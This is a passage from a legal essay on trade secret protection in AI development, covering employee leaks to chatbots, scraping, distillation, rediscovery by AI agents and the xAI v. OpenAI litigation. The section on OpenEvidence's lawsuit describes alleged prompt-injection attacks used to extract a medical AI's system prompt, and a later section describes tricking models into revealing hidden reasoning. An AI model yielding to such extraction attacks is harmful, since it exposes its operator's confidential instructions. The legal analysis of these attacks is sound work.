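The owner must take reasonable precautions, but they need not be perfect. In *United States v. Liew*, a criminal case over trade secrets for making a white pigment, the Ninth Circuit held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the secret had never leaked. Hrdy writes that courts defer a good deal to technical barriers, such as passwords and compiled code, and to terms of use that restrict what customers may do. They have been less forgiving when a company openly showed software features to users without a confidentiality term. By the same reasoning, Hrdy doubts that a company has taken reasonable measures if simple prompting can extract the information. The law does not set a required level of technical security for model weights.

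Employees can undo these precautions by pasting confidential material into an AI assistant. In 2023, Samsung engineers uploaded proprietary source code to ChatGPT to optimize the code and check it for errors, and Samsung responded by banning the tool (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The danger is greater for an AI developer, because the company that runs the assistant may be a direct competitor.

In January 2026, the federal court for the Northern District of California addressed disclosure to an AI assistant in *Trinidad v. OpenAI Inc*. Rebecca Trinidad, who had no lawyer, said OpenAI had taken "protocols and frameworks" she had developed in conversations with ChatGPT. They included a way for several AI agents to work together, which she said OpenAI had released in a developer guide called "Deep Research Agent". Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the trade secret claim because she had not alleged any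 reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret. By her own account, she had developed them with ChatGPT, which meant giving them to OpenAI. Tigar quoted the rule from the *Monsanto* decision that disclosing a trade secret to people with no duty of confidentiality ends the right to it.

Trinidad replied that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's output. Tigar answered that owning information does not make it secret. She also argued that the terms were coercive and unfair, so her consent to them was invalid. Tigar considered this irrelevant because the question was whether she had guarded the information, not whether the contract bound her. He did not let her amend the complaint, which he said rested on the "highly improbable notion" that she had greatly improved ChatGPT by using it.

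The decision is a weak guide to cases where a company's employee pastes code into an AI tool. Trinidad disclosed her own ideas and then sued the recipient, and the judge did not believe more facts could save her case. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) pairs it with *United States v. Heppner*, in which Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect documents created with a publicly available AI tool. Privilege has its own rules, but both judges refused to treat material as confidential after someone had shared it with such a tool.

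Suppose one of Alder's engineers violates company policy by pasting 200 lines of training code into a rival's consumer assistant. Six months later, a third company steals the same code from Alder's servers. The thief will argue that Alder had already lost the secret. Mondaq's *ChatGPT Business Use May Cause Loss of Trade Secret Protections* quotes *Defiance Button*, a 1985 appeals court decision in which the judges wrote that even accidental disclosure ends a trade secret. But a post on LexBlog suggests that information given to ChatGPT might remain a trade secret until OpenAI trains a model on it, because third parties cannot see it before then.

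The second argument is better on whether the code has become generally known. A single copy on a provider's server does not spread it through the industry, and a model trained on the code may never reproduce it. The argument does less to show that Alder took reasonable measures, which depends on what Alder did before and after the paste. It would help if Alder had banned consumer assistants, given its engineers an approved one and asked the provider to delete the code as soon as it learned of the paste. A company that knew its engineers pasted code into consumer assistants every day and ignored it would have a much worse case.

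The type of account also matters. Hrdy notes that OpenAI and its business customers promise each other confidentiality, but OpenAI makes no such promise to users under its ordinary consumer terms. Consumers can ask OpenAI not to train on their content, but this does not oblige OpenAI to keep it confidential. The law firm Ropes & Gray recommends business terms that also restrict human review and give the customer rights to deletion and audits. Under such terms, sending code to an AI provider looks more like storing it with a cloud company, which does not normally end its secrecy.

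### What belongs to the engineer

Employees may take their general skills to another job, but not their employer's secrets. Under the Ninth Circuit's model instruction, facts that an employee memorizes at work can be trade secrets if they meet the definition, while "personal skills, talents, or abilities" cannot. The Directive likewise gives employers no ground for limiting employees' use of experience and skills they honestly acquired in the normal course of their work.

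An engineer leaving Alder after four years might be able to tell from a graph of a model's errors during training that the run is about to fail. That is a skill, even though the engineer learned it on Alder's computers. Alder's formula for repeating failed problems is a secret, even if the engineer takes it only in memory. The engineer might also believe that difficult problems should come late in training and that repeating data does less harm than most people think. That belief falls between a skill and a secret. It comes from watching about 200 of Alder's runs, and the engineer could not say which ones.

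This middle ground is especially large in machine learning because engineers can rarely predict from theory which settings will work for a new model. Their expertise consists largely of remembered results, and most of those come from an employer's private experiments. In a field with better theory, a new employer could often derive the same answer from a textbook, and the former employer would find it harder to claim that answer as a trade secret.

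The problem is worse for large models because only a few companies can afford the computers for the biggest training runs. What their engineers learn may be unknown elsewhere, which favours the employer. But if everything learned on those runs belonged to the employer, an engineer could hardly work on large models for anyone else. AI assistants at work add to the confusion, and DLA Piper expects disputes over who owns an employee's knowledge of how to prompt a company's AI tools, and over assistants that preserve what would otherwise exist only in someone's memory.

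Judges can ask whether the knowledge is a specific fact or a general judgment, and whether other experienced engineers share it. The answers are enough to decide the easy cases. Whether the belief about difficult problems counts as a trade secret depends largely on how Alder describes it. "Our approach to ordering data" would include ordinary skill, but a table giving the proportion of difficult problems at each stage of training might identify a secret that the engineer could avoid using.

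### Describing the secret without giving it away

A plaintiff has to describe its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge. In the Seventh Circuit's *NEXT Payment Solutions, Inc. v. CLEAResult Consulting, Inc.* (2026), the plaintiff had developed appointment-scheduling software for a customer that later switched to another system. According to Chambers, NEXT claimed 34 software modules and several combinations of them as trade secrets, but described them by their functions, such as managing appointments. JD Supra's *February Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that the trial judge compared this to accusing someone of stealing a secret apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe.

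The appeals court agreed in January 2026, in a case begun in 2017. Willkie's *Seventh Circuit Drills Down on Defining a Trade Secret Under the DTSA* (2026) explains that NEXT had to describe how its software worked as well as what it did. The judges suggested that source code or algorithms could have been enough, but did not require them in every software case. Alder would lose under this standard if it claimed "a proprietary method for improving mathematical reasoning". It would need to give the formula that sets the intervals and explain how the training program applies it.

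Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* warns that it is hard to describe a trade secret precisely when even a system's designers may not understand how it operates. Nobody can explain what each of several hundred billion weights in a model does, but a developer can identify the file of weights exactly with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters a single number. A court would probably accept the hash, together with sealed access to the file, much as it accepts source code. It is harder to describe a lesson from failed experiments, because a precise description may give away everything of value in it.

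When a plaintiff must describe its secret depends on which law it sues under. California's section 2019.210 requires a plaintiff suing under state law to identify its secret with "reasonable particularity" before discovery (the stage of an American lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant evidence) begins on that secret. The Ninth Circuit held in *Quintara Biosciences, Inc. v. Ruifeng Biztech, Inc.* (2025) that the federal DTSA contains no such rule.

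Quintara and Ruifeng, two DNA-sequencing companies, worked together until 2019. Quintara alleged that Ruifeng then locked it out of its office, took its equipment and hired its staff. Quintara sued only under the DTSA, but Judge Alsup, who had also presided over *Waymo*, applied California's rule and ordered Quintara to list the elements of each secret as precisely as the claims in a patent. Quintara filed longer descriptions under seal. Alsup struck out nine of its eleven claimed secrets before discovery had progressed far, and a jury later rejected the only one that reached trial.

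In August 2025, the appeals court ruled that the lower court had abused its discretion by striking out the nine secrets. Whether a description is particular enough is a question of fact, so a court should usually decide it at trial or on summary judgment, which allows a judge to rule without a trial if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute. Before that, a plaintiff should normally have a chance to refine its description through discovery. The ruling is consistent with *NEXT*, where the plaintiff's description was still too vague at summary judgment.

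*Quintara* helps a plaintiff that suspects theft but has not seen the rival's systems. It also creates a risk for the rival, because Alder could read the rival's training code and then adjust its description of the secret to match. The Ninth Circuit recognised that discovery can turn into a fishing expedition and suggested that a judge could first limit it to whether the plaintiff had identified its secrets. The court left open whether California's rule binds federal courts when a plaintiff adds a state-law claim. AI companies often sue under both federal and state law, so they may still face California's earlier deadline.

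A plaintiff therefore has good reason to be vague at the start and precise later. An appeals court had earlier observed that a precise claim shows a rival "where the real secrets lie". xAI faced a version of this problem when it challenged a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. It argued that details of its datasets were valuable secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge refused in March to suspend the law and criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but not a likelihood. xAI appealed.

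Judges usually address this dilemma with a protective order, which controls who may see a secret and what they may do with it. Alder would file its formula under seal, leaving only a general description in the public record. An "attorneys' eyes only" order would let the rival's outside lawyers and approved experts read the formula, but not its own engineers. The DTSA also lets an owner explain under seal why information should stay confidential before a court orders its disclosure.

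Protective orders work less well in a field as small as AI because the people best qualified to judge whether a training method is new are likely to work for a competitor or may join one later. They can return the documents when the case ends, but they will still remember a one-sentence formula.

European courts have less freedom to exclude the rival's own people. Under recital 25 of the Directive, a court may restrict access to evidence and hearings, but the restricted group should include at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers. That person must keep the information confidential, even after the case ends, for as long as it stays secret. To sue in Europe, Alder would have to accept that someone at the rival company will read its formula.

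## Improper means, reverse engineering and distillation

Even if Alder proves that its formula is a trade secret, a rival may use it unless someone along the way obtained it by improper means or broke a duty to protect it. The United States Code's examples of improper means are theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breaching a duty of secrecy, inducing someone else to breach one, and espionage "through electronic or other means". The statute excludes reverse engineering, independent derivation (independent discovery) and "any other lawful means of acquisition".

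Under the official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is proper only if the rival obtained the product fairly, for example by buying it on the open market. A company that steals a prototype and takes it apart has still used improper means.

The rival must actually have used one of these lawful routes. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, an archived guide for prosecutors, advises that defendants cannot escape liability by claiming that the secret "could have been discovered by reverse engineering". Someone who copies Alder's code is liable even if a good engineer could have worked out the formula in six months.

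### Conduct that breaks no other law

In March 1969, an unidentified client hired Rolfe and Gary Christopher, photographers in Beaumont, Texas, to take pictures of a plant that du Pont was building to make methanol by a secret process. They took sixteen photographs from an aeroplane. Parts of the process were still visible from above, and du Pont said a skilled person could work out the rest from the pictures. The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, broken no aviation rule, deceived nobody and owed du Pont no duty of confidence.

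In *E.I. duPont deNemours & Company, Inc. v. Rolfe Christopher et al* (1970), Judge Goldberg held for a federal appeals court that du Pont had a valid claim. He wrote that a competitor may use a secret process if it reverse engineers the finished product or does its own research, but may not skip that work by taking the process from an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. He adopted the 1939 Restatement's test, under which improper means "fall below the generally accepted standards of commercial morality and reasonable conduct".

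Goldberg did set some limits, accepting that companies may have to put up ordinary fences and roofs and that a competitor is free to study a rival's prices and products. The drafters of the Uniform Act later cited the flight as an example of otherwise lawful conduct that is improper in the circumstances.

*Christopher* is less certain to hold under the DTSA, because Congress excluded "any other lawful means of acquisition" from the definition of improper means, and a flight that broke no other law seems to qualify. Du Pont could reply that this reasoning is circular, since the flight is not lawful if trade secret law forbids it. The Restatement's test also depends on which practices businesses in an industry accept, and AI companies disagree about which practices are acceptable.

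### Collecting what anyone may see

Compulife sells software that compares life insurance quotes using an encrypted database of insurers' rates. The database as a whole is not public, but anyone can get individual quotes free on the company's website. Competitors used a bot to request more than 43 million quotes in four days, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, an article by Tishler (2026), a lawyer at Beck Reed Riden.

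In 2020, the federal appeals court that covers Florida said that looking up quotes by hand would generally be proper, but that using a bot to take a large part of the database could be improper, according to Proskauer's *Wholesale scraping of public data may be trade secret misappropriation* (2020). The judges compared the bot's copying to *Christopher*, where the secret was also exposed to view. They did not find the competitors liable but sent the case back for new findings, as Justia's *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman* (2020) notes.

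After a second trial, the competitors lost on the trade secret claim, and the trial judge awarded Compulife about $184,000 in compensation and $368,000 in punitive damages. The appeals court affirmed in August 2024. Judge Brasher (2024), in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Moses Newman*, wrote that scraping, or automatically collecting data from websites, "may be perfectly legitimate". But these competitors had copied the order of Compulife's code so that their requests would work, and one of them had obtained the software by pretending to work with a licensed customer. The court treated the Florida and federal claims as equivalent, so it did not examine the DTSA's exclusion of lawful means.

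Two other parts of the ruling could help an AI developer. The court thought it was enough that the competitors had taken so much of the database that they threatened Compulife's business, even though nobody knew what share they had taken. The court also reasoned that a method of spying can be improper even if the owner did nothing to guard against it. Compulife had never limited how many quotes a visitor could request.

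McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, describes the 2020 decision as the first from a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand liability for scraping. A website can cap the number of requests cheaply, whereas du Pont would have needed to build a roof over a construction site, so it is fair to ask why the law should protect a company that never set a cap.

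### Tricking a model into revealing its instructions

OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway Medical raised the question of whether typing into a chat box can count as improper means. OpenEvidence restricts who may use its medical service, and in February 2025 it accused Pathway of impersonating a medical provider in Pensacola, Florida, to gain access, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). Its complaint alleged dozens of "prompt injection" attacks, which are inputs written to make a model disregard its instructions. OpenEvidence said Pathway wanted the stolen information for a "copycat" platform.

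In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had not alleged access to any non-public information and that sending prompts through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

This argument applies better to the interface than to what came out of it. A system prompt is a text that someone wrote and stored, and OpenEvidence did not offer it to customers. Getting the model to recite it is more like persuading a receptionist to read out an internal memo than like taking apart a machine. However, the law on misrepresentation developed around people who believe lies, and it is unclear whether anyone can deceive a model in the legal sense. The alleged impersonation fits the statute more easily, because it would have deceived OpenEvidence itself about who was using the service. Bloomberg Law's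 *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reports that lawyers and law professors found the trade secret claim the most interesting part of the suit.

OpenEvidence's suits against Pathway, Veracity Health and Doximity all appear to have ended without a ruling on whether prompt injection is improper means. OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025, after Doximity bought Pathway. It kept the right to bring the claims again and planned to pursue them against Doximity, which it was also suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). About a week later, it settled a similar case against Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) reported in October 2026 that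 the Doximity case had settled as well.

### How distillation works and who stands accused

Distillation trains one model on another's outputs and does not require a system prompt or any other stored text. Suppose Alder sells access to its mathematics model, and a rival, Cedar, sends it a million problems. Cedar saves the worked solutions and trains its own model on them, adjusting its weights to make it more likely to write what Alder's model wrote. Cedar never sees Alder's weights or training formula, and its own model may have a different size and design.

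Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Tishler contrasts a reported cost of over $2 billion to develop GPT-5 with about $6 million in computing for DeepSeek's R1, which OpenAI alleges was partly a product of distillation. The comparison exaggerates the saving because the $6 million figure covers only the final training run of the model R1 was built on, leaving out salaries, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

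In 2016, researchers showed that they could reconstruct simple models behind paid prediction services by querying them. One of the affected companies answered that stealing a model would violate intellectual property law. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues pointed out that the company had assumed this without proof. They thought that copyright would probably not help, because a reconstructed model is unlikely to share the original's code, but that trade secret law might help an owner that had taken reasonable precautions.

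The accusations became much larger in 2026. In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were automatically collecting outputs to train a competing model. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said they were targeting Claude's abilities in reasoning, coding and acting as an agent. The figures, reported by Tishler, average about 670 exchanges per account. A busy honest customer could easily match that, so the false accounts were more suspicious than the number of exchanges on each.

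On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

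Elon Musk's testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI gave the Chinese officials some support. Under cross-examination, Musk admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Validating a model means checking its answers against another model's, rather than training on them. The two can look alike from the outside, because Anthropic can see from its logs how many questions an account asked but not what the customer did with the answers. Tishler expects defendants to use this ambiguity as a defence, and a developer would then need evidence from inside the rival company.

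If distillation is standard practice, that matters in court, because the Restatement's test depends on what businesses generally accept. But the leading American developers forbid it in their terms of use. Many companies ban customers from distilling their models, and some of these companies distil models they buy access to, so neither side can claim an accepted standard.

### Whether distillation takes a secret

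A developer that sues over distillation has to establish each of these premises:

1. The developer holds a trade secret in its model.
2. By collecting outputs, the distiller acquires or uses that secret, instead of just imitating the model's behaviour.
3. The distiller's means are improper.

A single answer is not secret, because the developer sells it to a customer who is usually free to publish it. The developer could rely on *Compulife* and claim that millions of answers together are a secret, as the database was. Tishler thinks a court could easily extend the case this way, but there are two important differences. Compulife's database existed before anyone scraped it, while a model's answers do not exist until a customer requests them. Compulife's public website was also meant for people, and the court objected to a bot collecting more from it than any person could. AI developers sell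 access through interfaces designed for software, charge by volume, and usually welcome heavier use.

The contents of the weights are a better candidate for the secret, since nobody outside the company has the weights. Tishler quotes an analysis that calls these contents "the aggregate of learned representations", which the owner offers only through controlled access. But they are hard to describe precisely enough for a court, since "the ability to solve hard mathematics problems" is no more precise than the descriptions that failed in *NEXT*.

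The second premise depends partly on how much distillation transfers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters were impressed, but the models had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style and closed little of the gap on tasks their training examples covered poorly. Later results were much stronger. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes training smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's own reasoning. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a same-sized model DeepSeek trained by trial and error.

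Distillation can therefore transfer real ability without transferring the trade secret behind it. Cedar's model can get better at mathematics even if nobody at Cedar learns that Alder repeats failed problems at certain intervals. *Silvaco*, in which Intel ran a program without seeing its stolen source code, suggests that benefiting from a secret is different from using it.

Alder could object that a thief who copies a file of weights does not understand them either, and courts would hardly excuse the thief. The objection is a good one, but the thief has the actual numbers, whereas Cedar has new ones that produce similar answers. The second premise probably fails for training methods. It is arguable for weights, especially if a distiller collects enough answers to match the original model on almost every input.

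The developer's best case may be one where a distiller tricks a model into showing reasoning that the developer hides from all its customers. The distiller then obtains text that the developer never offered for sale and that can show step by step how the model reached its answers. This claim would look more like OpenEvidence's than Compulife's.

On the third premise, an honest customer has a strong defence. Cedar paid for the product, studied it and built a competitor, which is what reverse engineering normally involves. Developers answer that *Christopher* condemned a rival for skipping the cost of research. But du Pont's plant was still under construction. A model on sale to the public is a finished product, and Goldberg expressly allowed competitors to analyse finished products.

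False accounts weaken this defence considerably. The statute lists misrepresentation as improper means, and the comment to the Uniform Act requires a reverse engineer to obtain the product fairly. A distiller might argue that its lie made no difference because any customer could have bought the same answers. That argument could work for a company that used a false name only to avoid attention, but it is weak for a company that the developer refuses to serve, as Anthropic refuses to serve companies in China, because that company needed the lie to get access. Even so, fraud only establishes the third premise. A person who lies to get into a public lecture has not stolen a secret, and a developer still has to show that its answers revealed one.

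### How much terms of use can add

Most developers' terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. The DTSA treats breaching a duty of secrecy as improper means, but these terms do not impose that duty, because customers may show the outputs to anyone. A more useful provision for developers covers anyone who uses a trade secret after acquiring it in circumstances that create a duty to "limit the use of the trade secret". Terms of use could create such a duty, but only if the customer received a trade secret.

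Tishler considers it an open question whether breaking such terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a case about ordinary software, a federal court in California decided that it does not. The defendant had accepted a licence that banned reverse engineering and then allegedly reverse engineered the program. The court dismissed the trade secret claim because, under California's statute, reverse engineering alone is not improper means. The licence could still support a claim for breach of contract. The EU Trade Secrets Directive gives more weight to contracts that forbid reverse engineering, but it also permits the study of products "made available to the public", and it isn't clear that a contract can remove that permission.

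Henderson and Lemley doubt that the terms do much even as contracts. Their case against the terms that ban competing models runs as follows:

1. Copyright probably protects neither a model's weights nor its outputs.
2. Federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that resemble copyright, so a court may refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying unprotected material.
3. If a customer posts answers online, a competitor can train on them without having agreed to any terms.
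4. Antitrust law and other rules of public policy may invalidate terms whose purpose is to prevent competition.
5. Other laws, such as the federal anti-hacking statute, are unlikely to fill the gap.

Henderson and Lemley add that, as of late 2024, developers had suspended some accounts but none had sued for damages or an injunction under its terms. They cite Stanford's Alpaca, a small model that researchers trained in 2023 on answers from an OpenAI model, as one of many projects that did what such terms prohibit. Meta banned the use of Llama 2's outputs to improve other language models, then dropped the ban for Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley find it odd that companies that trained on other people's writing, often without permission, now want to stop others from training on their models' outputs. They advise developers to rely more on technical measures and want legislatures to decide which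 uses of AI to prohibit.

The second step is open to challenge because American courts disagree about it. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, which copyright does not protect. The court reasoned that a contract binds only those who accept it, while copyright binds everyone. The federal appeals court in New York took a narrower view in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) and refused to let a website use its terms to stop Google from copying song lyrics whose copyright the site didn't own.

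The strongest answer to Henderson and Lemley, which avoids this disagreement, is that copyright law overrides state law, whereas the DTSA is a federal statute. A developer could therefore bring a DTSA claim over false accounts even if a court had refused to enforce any of its terms. The terms would still be evidence that the developer had taken reasonable measures and that the distiller knew it was unwelcome. This answer is persuasive about fraud, but the developer would still need a trade secret, which a contract claim does not require. Because enforceable terms would let a developer ignore the first two premises about secrecy, Henderson and Lemley's doubts remain a serious problem for developers.

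A trade secret claim is even harder to bring against a company that builds on someone else's distilled model. Tishler imagines a startup that builds on a free, downloadable model and later learns that its maker distilled it from a commercial one. The startup never agreed to the commercial model's terms or collected its outputs. It would be liable only if the model contained a trade secret and the startup knew, or had reason to know, how the maker had obtained the secret. A public advisory naming the maker would make it harder for a startup to claim that it had no reason to know.

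### When AI systems rediscover secrets

Unlike distillation, independent discovery does not require access to a rival's model. It requires only time and computing power, and AI systems that can run experiments reduce the time. The law does not limit how quickly a rival may discover something or what tools it may use. If Cedar's AI agents test ten thousand ways of ordering training problems over a weekend and arrive at Alder's formula, Cedar may use it.

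Suppose Alder has five rivals, each with a 2% chance per month of finding the formula independently. The chance that at least one succeeds each month is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%, so Alder can expect to keep its lead over all of them for about ten months. If AI agents raise each rival's chance to 10% a month, the combined chance rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, and the expected lead falls to about two and a half months. This assumes that the rivals search separately. Rivals that use similar AI models may try similar ideas, in which case Alder might keep its lead somewhat longer and then lose it to several of them at once. Alder's own agents would also be finding new methods, so its overall position might not get worse.

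Faster discovery also weakens circumstantial evidence of copying. If Cedar hires an Alder engineer and soon adopts Alder's formula, a court may infer that Cedar copied it, but Cedar's AI agents might have found it without the engineer's help. To test this, Cedar could rerun its agents a hundred times with only public documents and count how often they find the formula. Thirty successes would make independent discovery believable, while none would cast doubt on it. Even thirty successes would not excuse Cedar if other evidence showed that it had copied the formula.

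An AI agent can keep a record of every prompt, experiment and result, which is better proof of independent work than most human researchers leave. But the record may also show that the former Alder engineer told the agents to try repeating failed problems at growing intervals. In that case, the agents did not discover the formula independently, even though they did all the experiments. Software companies have long dealt with this risk through clean rooms, in which the people who write a new program never see the original. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used this method to make a compatible version of the IBM PC's built-in software. Cedar could do the same by keeping former Alder employees away from the agents' instructions.

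A secret is harder to keep out of the AI model itself. If an Alder engineer pasted the formula into a consumer assistant, and the provider trained its next model on the conversation, Cedar's agents running on that model might propose the formula because it was in the training data. Cedar would probably not be liable, because it had no reason to know where the formula came from, and perhaps nobody could ever find out.

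All of this threatens ideas more than files. Rivals can rediscover a one-sentence formula cheaply if they can test it on a small model, and more slowly if it works only in training runs that cost millions of dollars. They will not rediscover Alder's exact weights, because training involves so many random choices that even Alder could hardly produce the same numbers by training again. If Cedar has an identical file, it can't claim that its agents found the weights on their own.

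## Employees who leave for a rival

An engineer who joins a rival can tell it in an afternoon what its own experiments might take months to find. A court has to decide separately whether the engineer broke a duty to the former employer and whether the rival did anything wrong. In the AI cases so far, former employers have often had good evidence about the engineer's conduct and very little about the rival's.

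### What a departing employee owes

American employees owe their employer loyalty while they work there. Alder's engineer may privately interview with Cedar and accept its offer, but may not gather Alder's files to use in the new job. After leaving, the engineer may use general skills to compete with Alder, but still may not use or disclose its trade secrets. That duty exists even without a written contract, but most AI developers use one because it can also cover confidential information that doesn't qualify as a trade secret and can require employees to certify that they have returned everything.

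xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li, filed on 28 August 2025, relies on several of these duties at once. It accuses Li of breaching his confidentiality agreement and exit certificate, misappropriating trade secrets under the DTSA, breaking California's computer access law and committing fraud. xAI said that Li, who had helped to develop its chatbot Grok, took its secrets in July after accepting a job at OpenAI and selling $7 million in xAI stock, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025). It alleged that he had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account.

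Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California granted a temporary restraining order five days later. The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to surrender his devices and accounts for up to 14 days so that examiners could find and delete xAI's information. Until xAI confirmed the deletion, he could not take any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, or discuss the subject with OpenAI's staff. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

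Li also faced a criminal investigation. According to Beck Reed Riden, the FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. Li argued that listing the places where he had stored xAI's data would amount to testifying against himself. Judge Lin ordered him to attend a deposition but let him invoke his right to silence in response to individual questions. xAI was still suing Li in June 2026, and he denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026).

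### When the new employer is liable

Hiring someone who took Alder's files does not by itself make Cedar liable. If Cedar acquires, uses or discloses one of Alder's secrets, its liability, like Birch's, depends on whether it knew or had reason to know where the secret came from. Cedar can also be liable for inducement if it persuades the engineer to break a duty of secrecy.

Under vicarious liability, a general rule of employment law, Cedar can be responsible for an engineer who uses Alder's secret on the job, even if no manager knows about it. The rule covers only what people do as part of their work for Cedar. If the engineer copies files before joining Cedar and never uses them there, Alder needs evidence that Cedar itself was involved.

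### xAI v. OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left in quick succession that summer, nearly all of them for OpenAI, and xAI alleged that OpenAI had orchestrated the departures to get its secrets. Apart from Li, the main accusation concerned Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer who had allegedly copied source code to a personal device before joining OpenAI.

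OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) argued that none of xAI's allegations showed a secret reaching OpenAI. A recruiter had sent Li a link that xAI thought led to a cloud storage location. OpenAI said it led to paperwork about pay and benefits, and xAI itself alleged that Li uploaded the code to his own account. By xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before his first day at OpenAI. xAI responded with a longer complaint that described its secrets in more detail.

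Judge Lin dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026). She acknowledged that several employees had taken confidential information at around the same time, and that two of them had used an encrypted app to talk to the same OpenAI recruiter, but she found this was not enough to infer that OpenAI had encouraged them.

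The evidence about the others was weaker still. One had tried to open an xAI document on data centre optimisation after starting at OpenAI, but failed. Two had kept work chats on personal devices. xAI did not accuse another two of taking anything. Lin thought xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but OpenAI was the only defendant. She wrote that "mere possession of trade secrets is not sufficient to constitute misappropriation".

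xAI's early success against Li had made its case against OpenAI harder. As Beck Reed Riden points out, the restraining order kept Li from starting at OpenAI, so xAI could not claim that he had used its secrets there. xAI probably had little choice, since leaving Li free to start would have put at risk the very secrets it was suing to protect.

Judge Lin gave xAI three weeks to revise its dismissed suit against OpenAI. xAI asked for a six-month pause to investigate, but she refused because she said it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

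The new complaint, filed in March, centred on a presentation that Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI said OpenAI wanted to learn about Grok 4, released in July 2025, because OpenAI's forthcoming update to ChatGPT "could not compete" on complex reasoning. xAI also described OpenAI as "lagging" in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and other techniques that Li understood. OpenAI had told the court in 2025 that the presentation never happened. But at this stage a judge has to assume that the facts in a complaint are true, so xAI only needed to allege facts that made its accusation plausible.

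On 15 June 2026, Lin ruled that xAI still had not supplied them. She wrote that xAI was treating a question about a candidate's experience as encouragement to reveal trade secrets. MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her calling such questions "a routine part of the hiring process". A different rule could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026). Lin also found no sign that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential. She called further amendment "futile" and dismissed the case with prejudice, which bars xAI from filing the same claim again.

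Companies can still get into legal trouble over what they ask job candidates. *Preliminary Injunction Granted In Trade Secrets Case Between 2 AI Data Platforms* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that in April 2026 another federal judge in California ordered an AI data-labelling company not to use or destroy information it had allegedly obtained while interviewing and then hiring a rival's employee. It is normal to ask candidates what they worked on, but an interviewer who asks what proportion of the data in Alder's last training run was mathematics is asking for a secret.

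The best objection to Lin's rulings is that they require facts a plaintiff can rarely get. If OpenAI had used xAI's code, the evidence would have been on OpenAI's servers, and xAI could not search them until its complaint survived a motion to dismiss. *Quintara* does not solve this problem, because a plaintiff still needs a plausible allegation of misappropriation to reach discovery. But if a few suspicious departures were enough to get discovery, any developer that lost a team could sue to inspect the servers of the company that hired it. xAI's case was also an unusually weak test of the rule, because the engineer facing the most serious accusations never worked for OpenAI.

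### Signs of use that outsiders can see

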